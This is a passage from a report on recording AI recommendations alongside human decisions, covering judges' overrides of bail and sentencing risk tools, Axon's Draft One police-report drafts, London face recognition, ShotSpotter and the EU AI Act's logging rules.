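where *M*<sub>j</sub> is the misconduct rate among the people judge *j* released, and *M*<sub>s(j)</sub> is the estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest. Comparing the two at the same release rate matters because a judge who simply prefers to release fewer people will usually have less misconduct without being any better at predicting it.

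On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the abstract of the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The main weak point is the line in step 2, since nobody observes a judge who releases every low scorer at every cut-off. The researchers got similar results when they extended the line in other ways. The results were also similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, so the weaker judges probably weren't just concentrating on one kind of misconduct.

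Ten per cent of the 62 judges is about six people, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify those six reliably, even with an average of around 600 cases per judge. Courts shouldn't publish rankings of judges based on data like these.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk levels and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded facts, so override rates would not have identified them. Age, politics and years on the bench did not distinguish them either, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

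Angelova and colleagues think the difference lies in how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. To test this, they trained a model to predict the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. Such a model copies a judge's usual habits and leaves out whatever else influenced a particular case. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, so those other influences were helping them. The influences were mostly noise for the weaker judges, who did worse than the model of theirs.

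Some of the noise came from the weaker judges giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warning signs noted by pretrial officers. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they put much more importance than the better judges on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

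These are correlations among a small group of judges, so it isn't clear that teaching the weaker ones to ask about money or mental health would close the gap. Trying it would take little effort, and the court could use its existing records to check whether it worked.

### Virginia's paper trail

Since the 1990s, Virginia has kept something like a paired record of the recommendation and the final sentence in felony cases. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in worksheets that produce the guideline range and, for eligible offenders, the risk score. If the score is low enough, someone ticks the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the cover sheet. The judge can find the score itself on the later pages. After sentencing, the court sends the Sentencing Commission all the sheets, including one with the final sentence.

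In Virginia, a judge who sentences outside the guidelines must give a written reason. The risk tool adds more lenient sentences to those that already count as following the guidelines. A judge can therefore reject the tool's recommendation for an alternative punishment, send a low-risk offender to prison for a term within the ordinary range, and still officially comply without giving a reason. As a result, Virginia could report compliance of around 80% while judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative punishment.

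It's also hard to say who the reviewer was. Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defence lawyers can see the risk results while they negotiate. If they agree on a sentence that departs from the tool's recommendation and the judge approves it, the database records a departure that the prosecutor, rather than the judge, may have chosen.

Stevenson and Doleac compared nonviolent offenders on either side of the cut-off and found that the advice had some influence. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But introducing the tool in 2002 had no overall effect on how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison because, as in Dane County, harsher and more lenient decisions cancelled out. There was no robust evidence that fewer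 people reoffended, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

For this comparison, the researchers could not work out what the tool would have recommended before its launch, because the state's data lacked the exact inputs for people who never received a score. So they compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the launch. In Allegheny County, however, researchers could run the child-welfare tool on reports from before it existed.

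### When an override is not a mistake

Judges in Virginia often departed from the risk score by treating young people leniently. Young people scored as high-risk because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but courts have long regarded them as less to blame for what they do.

| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
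|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

In these overrides, the judges may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that a 19-year-old should get a second chance. Many would still count as errors if they were scored by whether the young person reoffended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the "omitted payoff" problem because a decision reflects goals besides the one the tool measures, so it can't be read as a prediction. Bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city largely avoid the problem because judges there may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. At sentencing, no one can tell whether an override failed unless the record includes the judge's reason.

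No legitimate goal explains a departure based on race. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across Virginia, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. In the courts that responded most to the tool, disparities grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Detecting the second cause requires a record of the scores as well as the sentences.

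In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that always following the tool would have meant less incarceration overall but harsher sentences for young defendants.

### Who gets the blame

A 2011 Kentucky law required risk assessment in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study found that judges changed how they set bail at first but then drifted back towards their old habits, much as judges in Virginia did.

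Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses the Kentucky reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk information behind it, which most records don't distinguish. Judges were given the same predicted risk, but received an explicit recommendation only in some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. The judges already had the risk information, so the recommendation must have influenced them in some other way. Albright suggests that following a recommendation gives judges some protection from blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

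Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders may have worked the same way. It could only authorise longer sentences, but sentences fell after its introduction. One explanation Stevenson and Doleac offer is that a low score protected judges from a political backlash when they wanted to be lenient.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Defendants' misconduct barely changed. A court administrator who saw only the falling override rate might have thought the judges had come to trust the tool.

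A log entry such as "the judge had the risk score" would cover Kentucky judges with and without a recommendation, who behaved quite differently.

### Probation officers who change the risk level

Overrides can be easier to study in probation because the officer changes the risk level itself. If the file keeps both levels, researchers can later check which one better predicted reoffending.

Thomas Cohen and colleagues compared original and changed risk levels for people under federal supervision in the United States in a 2016 study in *Federal Probation*, and Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent did the same for offenders in Quebec in 2018. In both places, the changed levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. When US federal officers changed a level, they nearly always raised it.

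This is fairly strong evidence that the officers' changes didn't improve the predictions, but the changes may still have served a purpose. Many of the federal changes followed a policy of supervising certain groups, such as sex offenders, more closely whatever their score. An agency might reasonably do that because it fears a rare but terrible crime, even if most of these people are unlikely to be arrested for anything. Closer supervision could also prevent some offences, making a justified increase look like a mistake, or catch offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, making an unjustified increase look correct. A probation service that wants to learn from its overrides should at least record which ones the policy required and which ones the officer chose.

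### Why the studies disagree

The judge in Dane County seems to have done better than the tool, while nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool. The results may differ partly because the two studies asked different questions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the tool's actual recommendations, including how strict they were. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in only 25%. Angelova and colleagues set strictness aside by letting the algorithm release exactly as many people as each judge did. An invented court with 100 defendants, 20 of whom would offend if released on a promise, shows how much this can matter:

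| | Cash bails | Needless cash bails | Offenders missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Tool at its own cut-off | 36 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The tool in this example ranks defendants perfectly but still makes worse decisions than the judge if its cut-off is too strict, so both studies could be right. Nobody has shown that Dane County's tool would make better decisions than judges at a different cut-off, and real tools are much worse at ranking. In a review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, six pretrial tools ranked a person who went on to offend or miss court above one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

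The judges also had different information. The mid-Atlantic judges mostly worked from a report, so they had little chance to learn anything from the defendant. A judge who decides at a hearing, as in Dane County, may learn more.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The overall results in Dane County and Virginia fit that conclusion, though Albright's finding shows that the effect on borderline cases can be large. A 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested that an algorithm could cut crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. That figure assumes the algorithm makes the decisions, but judges in real courts often overrule risk tools, which helps explain why the tools have fallen short of early hopes.

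The review also finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools. The best support is the Dane County trial, in which seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. I would be more cautious about applying the conclusion elsewhere. Judges who often override a tool aren't following it blindly, but they can still follow it when they should override it, and few studies have been able to check for this.

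Dyevre and Shahvaroughi leave open whether a better tool would change these results, since most courts still use points-based scores. Courts that have stored the inputs to their scores can start to find out without running another experiment. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the Dane County inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and compared its answers with the judge's decisions. It recommended needless cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Llama 3 is now well out of date, but anyone with the same records could repeat the test with a current model.

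## Do police keep the AI's first draft or first match?

Many criminal cases begin with a police report, and in some American departments AI now writes the first draft. The best-documented product is Draft One, which Axon, a maker of body cameras and Tasers, announced in 2024. At first, Draft One kept no copy of its drafts. California now requires police to keep the first draft, and Axon has added a setting that saves it, but the setting is off by default.

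### From body camera to signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera.
2. The officer enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer can also speak or type extra details.
3. A language model writes a draft from the transcript and those details, and leaves bracketed gaps for facts that nobody said aloud.
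4. The officer fills the gaps and corrects the text.
5. The officer types their name under a statement that the report matches their recollection, then submits the report or copies it into the department's own system.

Departments can turn on two further checks, one of which inserts absurd sentences into the draft and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. One such sentence claimed that an international spy network consisted of "highly trained squirrels". These are planted errors of a sort, but an officer could delete them and still miss that the draft has confused two witnesses.

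The other check makes officers change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, depending on the setting. This may discourage rubber-stamping, but it also makes the edits harder to interpret. At the 20% setting, an officer with an accurate 400-word draft still has to change about 80 words. Filling the gaps and moving words around both count towards the total, so anyone comparing the draft with the report could mistake rearranged words for corrections.

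### Why the drafts disappeared

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither the original draft nor any later version. Once an officer had pasted the text into the department's system and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the AI had written.

Axon deliberately designed Draft One not to keep the AI's first draft. At a roundtable about the product, an Axon manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, who may have to hand such records to the defence. A colleague argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. Axon made a similar argument in its statement in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, saying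 that Draft One mirrors the long-standing practice of saving only the final, approved report.

The comparison with a word processor isn't convincing, because a deleted AI sentence may show that the AI made something up, whereas a sentence that an officer types and deletes shows only that the officer had second thoughts. EFF similarly objects that the draft and the report come from two different parties.

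Some departments couldn't identify which reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "draft one".

Axon itself was comparing drafts with final reports. Its *FAQ* (2025), dated two weeks before EFF's investigation, describes a project in which a language model summarises what officers changed, after personal details are removed, so that the company can improve the product. Departments can withdraw from the project. The *FAQ* sorts officers' additions into types, such as physical evidence and witness statements, but gives no results. Axon evidently considers the comparison useful, and a police chief who wants to know whether officers are catching mistakes needs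 it at least as much.

### California's first-draft rule

California's SB 524 became law in October 2025 as *Penal Code section 13663*. Police must disclose in a report if they wrote any of it with AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies the AI's user and any footage that went into the report.

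The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence" and says that a draft is not an officer's statement, which addresses part of Axon's concern about disclosure. A defence lawyer can use the draft to ask why a sentence changed, but should find it harder to present the AI's mistake as the officer's own statement.

An earlier version of the bill would have required police to keep every draft, according to CalMatters' bill history (2025). The table compares the final law with what Draft One saves when a department turns on the new setting, which Axon scheduled for December 2025.

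| | Draft One with the setting on | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's first draft | Saves it | Requires it |
| Details the officer gave the AI beforehand | Doesn't save them | Doesn't require them |
| Edited versions before the final report | Doesn't save them | Doesn't require them |
| Who used the AI, and on which footage | Logs both | Requires both |
| The footage itself | Follows the department's own schedule | Doesn't require it |

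The second row is a bigger problem than it looks, because a researcher could credit the AI with the officer's own observation. Suppose the draft says that a man "appeared intoxicated". The model may have inferred this from slurred speech in the transcript, or the officer may have dictated it a minute earlier. Draft One's log shows that the officer added details but not what they were, so the researcher can't tell from it which happened.

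The third row matters because supervisors also change reports. In a study of 92 police supervisors, Adams and colleagues found that the supervisors approved only about 22% of reports as first submitted, which they say matches earlier estimates from the field. If most reports go back for changes, the difference between the first draft and the final report combines the officer's own corrections with those a sergeant prompted later.

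A department can also lose the draft by accident, because one option deletes it along with the footage. If a department keeps footage for two years and reports for ten, that option would delete the draft eight years earlier than California law allows. Axon's guide warns departments that keep reports longer than footage not to use it.

The law covers systems that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It may not cover an officer who types rough notes into a general-purpose chatbot, although the resulting draft would raise the same questions.

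### Rules elsewhere

Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires police departments to have a policy on generative AI and to put a disclaimer on reports written with it. The author must also certify that they checked the report for accuracy. EFF says California's law goes further, partly because it preserves the draft. With only a disclaimer, a defence lawyer knows to ask about the AI but has no draft to compare the report with. A 2026 bill, Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), proposed making departments publish their AI policies, which would help outsiders understand the rules but not check a particular report.

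The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further than either state by telling police it would not accept narratives produced with AI.

In Britain, disclosure rules may already cover some drafts. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) argues that when a language model invents evidence in a witness statement, the faulty version should go on the schedule of unused material, even if someone corrects the error before the witness signs. The schedule lists items that the prosecution holds but does not rely on, so the faulty version can be listed only if someone saved it.

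### What do officers correct?

No published study seems to have used retained drafts to measure this. The existing studies compare reports written with and without Draft One.

*No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial of writing speed, found that the software saved no time. Techdirt reports that officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, spent much of their time removing irrelevant material from the drafts, fixing inaccuracies and adding facts that the AI had missed. This list shows what goes wrong, but not how often officers made each kind of correction or how many errors they left in.

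Adams and colleagues gave supervisors 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of which involved Draft One, according to the ACLU. The supervisors couldn't tell which reports were AI-assisted. They rated those reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but approved them just as often as the others. The accuracy result is only moderately strong (*p* = 0.038, with several qualities tested), and it measures how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers.

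Axon's researchers got a more favourable result. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports. The experts preferred the AI-assisted reports on terminology and coherence, but there was no significant difference in completeness, neutrality or objectivity. The two studies needn't conflict, because they used different reports and different judges, and a report can read better yet contain more factual errors.

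Both studies compare officers working with AI to officers working alone. Neither can show whether officers improved the AI's drafts, because that requires comparing the drafts with the final reports. California's departments have had to keep the drafts since January 2026, so a department there could take 200 reports, list every substantive change and check each one against the footage. It would also need to check the unchanged sentences, since those contain the errors that officers missed. Outside researchers would need a department's cooperation because, as EFF notes, California exempts police narratives from public disclosure.

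A retained draft also can't show what the officer would have written alone. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Ian Adams, who worked on both the speed trial and the supervisor study, argues that officers will probably remember less of an event if they review a report instead of writing it. He suggests they start with their own outline or rough notes and let the AI turn those into prose. If the department saved the notes before the officer saw the AI's draft, it would have a record of the officer's first judgment as well as the draft and the final report.

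### Live face recognition in London

An officer's decision is much easier to compare with a face-recognition alert than with a page of prose. London's Metropolitan Police points cameras at a street and compares passers-by with a watchlist. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, the system raises an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

The most detailed public account of those decisions is a 2019 report by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed six of the force's trial deployments and followed each alert to its outcome.

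| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| The system raised an alert | 42 |
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers checked the person's identity and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers checked the person's identity and the match was right | 8 |

If all 16 rejections were correct, the officers screened out just over half of the known false alerts. But nobody checked the identities of those 16 people, so some may have been on the list, which is another instance of the selective labels problem.

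The technology has improved a great deal since then. For each deployment, the force now publishes figures including the watchlist size, the estimated number of faces scanned, and the numbers of alerts, false alerts and arrests. Its September 2025 annual report lists more than 3 million faces scanned over the previous year, 2,077 alerts, 10 false alerts and 962 arrests. The force gives the false-alert rate as 0.0003% of all faces scanned. False alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts, which is the more useful figure for an officer deciding whether to trust an alert.

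Alerts that didn't lead to an arrest weren't necessarily mistakes, because the police also use the watchlist to check on people who have to obey court-imposed conditions. To judge how well officers review alerts, one would need a line for each alert with the similarity score, the officer's verdict before any stop and the result of the identity check. Totals for a whole deployment can't provide that. (The EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply in London, sets a logging minimum for remote biometric identification that includes who verified the match.)

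The records also can't be used to count missed matches. If a wanted person walks past and the system raises no alert, it immediately deletes their biometric data, so officers have nothing to review. Measuring misses requires a separate test. In one published by Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 2023, volunteers whose faces were on a watchlist walked past the cameras. At one of the settings police use, the system missed 11% of them. People who are trying to avoid the police may be harder to recognise than volunteers.

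### A firework or a gunshot?

ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system, uses microphones around a city to locate loud bangs. Software gives each sound a first label, and a reviewer at the company listens to the recording and can change the label before the police get an alert.

In Chicago, this became an issue in the prosecution of Michael Williams, who was charged with murdering a passenger in his car in May 2020. Williams, who spent nearly a year in jail, said someone in another car had fired the shot. According to his lawyers' court filings, which Vice's Motherboard and the Associated Press reported on in 2021, the software had labelled the sound a firework with 98% confidence, and a reviewer changed the label to a gunshot. Months later, the filings said, another analyst moved the location about a mile, near where a camera had recorded Williams's car. Critics took these changes as evidence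 that the company altered its findings to suit the police.

The company, now called SoundThinking, denied this. It said that correcting the software's first label is a normal part of the reviewer's job and that the reviewer did so right after the sound. It also said the original alert and the later forensic report placed the shot at the same location.

The change of label is less suspicious, since a man had in fact been shot. The dispute over location is more serious because prosecutors used the location to tie the sound to Williams's car. To choose between the two accounts, a court would need saved copies of the original label and coordinates, with the time and author of every change. No court made that choice in the criminal case. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence, and in July 2021 a judge dismissed the charge at their request.

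## What does the EU AI Act require to be logged?

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to the risk it poses, requires automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, including some that police, courts, lenders and hospitals use. But no article expressly requires anyone to store the AI's recommendation together with the final human decision. The logging rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

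### Who and what the rules cover

The Act divides most duties between two parties. The *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The *deployer* uses it. If a hospital buys software that looks for bleeds in head scans, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. The system may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment, as many medical devices do. Or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples, and the annex also covers some uses in policing and the courts.

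The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs. A points formula written by hand may not meet this definition, so the logging rules might not apply to a European court that used one of the simpler risk tools described earlier.

### Article 12: recording events

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the main logging rule. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime, and the log must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

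1. identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone may have substantially modified it
2. helping the provider monitor the system after sale
3. helping the deployer monitor it in use

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't list specific items to log, such as the input, output, time or user. A company that sells credit scores therefore has to work out what to log from the article's three purposes. It almost certainly has to log the scores, since without them nobody could tell whether the model had become unreliable. It's much less clear whether the loan officer's decision must be logged, and the ICML paper on the "interaction-trace gap" criticises Article 12 for much the same reason.

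### The minimum for remote biometric identification

Article 12(3) sets explicit minimum logging requirements only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The table shows the four required items for an invented search.

| Required item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Period of use | 3 March, 14:00 to 16:00 |
| Reference database | Missing persons, version of 1 March |
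| Input that led to a match | Camera image 5512 |
| People who verified the result | Officers 31 and 47 |

The log has to identify the officers but doesn't have to record what they decided. If officer 31 confirmed the match and officer 47 rejected it, these four entries would look the same as if both had confirmed it. In the London deployments described earlier, a log with only the minimum items wouldn't have shown which alerts officers dismissed and which they acted on. The list also omits the similarity score and which person in the database the system picked out.

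The names are those of the people who confirm a match under Article 14(5), which requires at least two competent people to confirm it separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this rule where applying it would be disproportionate. It's unclear whether the log must then name anyone.

Police must also document each search of recorded footage in the case file and report on these searches every year. These records would show how often police searched, but not necessarily how often an officer rejected the result.

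### Article 14: the power to override

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

Article 14 guarantees reviewers the power to override the AI but doesn't require a record of how they use it. On its own, it would allow a "change" button that replaces the AI's answer without keeping a copy.

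Whether an AI system can log an override may depend on where the reviewer enters it. A radiologist who reverses a flag on the AI's own screen creates an event that the system can log. A loan officer who disregards a score may type "approved" into the bank's lending software, and the AI system never receives that decision.

A provider could close this gap through the instructions for use. In the current Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 14 lets the provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe those measures and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions. One sentence telling hospitals to save each output beside the signed diagnosis would therefore close much of the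 gap. But the provider decides whether to include that sentence, and has a reason to leave it out if it expects the comparison to make its product look bad.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

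If the AI's outputs are stored on the software company's server and the diagnoses are in the hospital's reporting system, the company has to keep its log, but these articles don't require either party to link the outputs to the diagnoses. The company could also delete the outputs after six months while the hospital keeps the diagnoses for decades.

Banks and other regulated financial institutions instead keep the logs as part of the documents that EU financial law already requires. For some banks, those documents include the records of overridden ratings under Article 172(3). A software company that supplies a bank's credit score usually isn't a financial institution, so the six-month minimum applies to the logs it holds.

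Six months is long enough for some of the outcomes described in earlier sections and far too short for others.

| Outcome | How long it took | Could a six-month log be gone by then? |
|---|---|---|
| A new hire in a low-skilled service job leaves | Median of 99 days | No, in more than half of cases |
| A woman whom police sent home as "low" risk dies | Seven weeks | No |
| A court drops a case that involved a disputed gunshot alert | About 14 months | Yes |
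| Cancers missed at screening come to light | Two years of follow-up in Sweden, 39 months in Britain | Yes, for many of them |
| Car loans approved by people default more often than a machine's | No clear gap after 12 months, about 8 percentage points after 36 | Yes |
| An offender commits a new crime after prison | Not before release | Yes, if the sentence exceeds six months |

The follow-up of rejected alerts planned in PRAIM, the German breast-screening study, would be impossible if the screening centres deleted their logs after six months, because they would learn which women had cancer but not which of them the AI had flagged.

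The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" is the best legal argument for keeping logs longer. If a model's purpose is to predict default within three years, nobody can use a log kept for only six months to check whether the model works. But the Act's retention rules don't mention outcomes, and a company that wants to save storage or limit its legal exposure will probably treat the six-month minimum as the norm.

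The Act is much stricter about technical documentation, which Article 18 requires the provider to keep for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator in year five could therefore read how the provider meant people to oversee the system but find none of the recommendations they had reviewed.

Regulators can ask to see a provider's logs, but only logs that still exist. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, order some companies to retain data. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and it excludes AI in medical devices and AI for the administration of justice.

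### Article 72: monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, to check whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements. These include effective human oversight under Article 14. To check that oversight is effective, a provider would want to know how often reviewers override the system and whether they are right to do so.

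The provider may struggle to get this information. The article refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider only "where relevant". Neither article covers the sensitive operational data of police forces, so a company that sells a risk tool to the police might never learn how officers' changes turned out.

Before the amendment, the Commission had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template. Adding override rates and linked outcomes to that template would be a fairly simple way to encourage paired records without amending the law again.

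### Does the Act imply a paired record?

One can argue from the log's purposes that the Act requires it to include the human's final decision. Suppose a credit model starts wrongly rejecting people who have just moved house. The number of applicants harmed depends on whether loan officers catch the mistakes or accept the model's advice. The model's scores are the same in either case, so a log meant to help identify risks would also need to show what the officers decided.

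The duty to report serious incidents is another reason to record both the AI's recommendation and the human's decision. A provider must report a death once it has established a causal link with its system, or as soon as it suspects one. It must then investigate. After a killing like that of Lobna Hemid, whom the Madrid police sent home with a "low" rating, the provider would need to know whether the officers had accepted the algorithm's rating or changed it, which the algorithm's output alone wouldn't show.

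The Act's wording supports several arguments against this reading. The list for biometric systems includes the people who check a result, but the general rule doesn't mention them, and lawyers often treat that kind of omission as deliberate. One can reply that the list sets a minimum for one kind of system and doesn't limit what the others must log. Article 12 also concerns the functioning of the AI system and the events it records automatically. A decision that someone types into different software isn't obviously an event in that system, and the provider, who has to design the log, may have no access to it.

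The Act probably requires a log of the AI's output and of any override that a reviewer makes through the system itself. It is less likely to cover a final decision that the deployer records elsewhere. In such cases, the Act more plausibly requires a log of whether the system displayed its result than of the final decision, because displaying a result is something the system does. Nothing in these articles suggests that anyone must record the reviewer's first judgment.

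Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively, as the European Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), and a ruling could take years.

### When the rules start

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging and oversight rules shortly before the first of them were due to apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

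| System | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act applies to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that starts using a new credit score in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it might never have to log anything under Article 12. But systems intended for public authorities, which would include many tools that police and courts use, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

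White & Case point out that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. The duty to monitor systems after sale is in Article 72, which belongs to a later chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It can't have much effect yet, because Chapter III contains the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

### Medical devices

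The full high-risk rules will still apply to medical devices. The amendment moved machinery, but not medical devices, to a separate group to which the Act's logging and oversight articles don't apply directly.

It did add a way to reduce the overlap between the AI Act and device law. Where device law gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements this affects.

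That range includes Article 12 on logging, Article 14 on oversight and Article 19 on the provider's duty to keep logs. It doesn't include Article 26, so hospitals would still have to keep any logs under their control. But if the Commission relaxed Article 12 for scan-reading software, they might have fewer logs to keep.

A separate reform of the EU's medical-device laws could go further. The Commission proposed it in December 2025, and the European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. If devices joined machinery in the separate group, a hospital's paired records would depend on device law and the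 hospital's own choices.

### Guidelines and standards

The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. In them, the Commission promises later guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. None of these guidelines will be binding, but companies without their own legal department are likely to follow them closely.

The Commission has also drafted a questionnaire for the fundamental-rights assessment that public bodies, lenders and some others must complete before first using a high-risk system (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The Act requires the assessment to describe how people will oversee the system. A question about how the organisation will record overrides would fit in that description, although a description written before the first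 case can't show whether the oversight works.

Technical standards will probably matter more than either document. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one the EU has formally listed, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

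The draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026. The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) contains the headings, scope and some definitions, but not the requirements. Some headings cover events that support monitoring after sale, events that help the deployer monitor the system, and storage and retention. The only heading that mentions reviewers is "Natural persons involved in review", and it falls under remote biometric identification. The requirements for other systems may still cover overrides, but the outline, like the Act, singles out human review only for biometrics.

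The draft is also written mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. It may therefore cover what the AI system should log but not the separate program where a loan officer or doctor enters the final decision.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies much of the technical basis for the European standard. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard had reached its final-draft stage by June 2026 and contains the technical specification, which the European standard connects to the AI Act. A company that wants to know whether it must log overrides will have to read both.

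Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3, which was still in development in October. Separating logging from oversight makes sense for the committees, but an override belongs to both subjects, so each committee could reasonably assume that the other will cover it. The two drafts should at least refer to a common record of the AI's output, the reviewer's action and the final decision.

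Outsiders have had trouble following such choices. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

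## What do data protection, employment and other AI laws require?

The AI Act's logging rules don't apply yet, but European data protection law already gives organisations a reason to keep paired records, because it restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. An organisation that says a person really decided may have to prove it, and the proof depends partly on how often its reviewers departed from the machine's advice.

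### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

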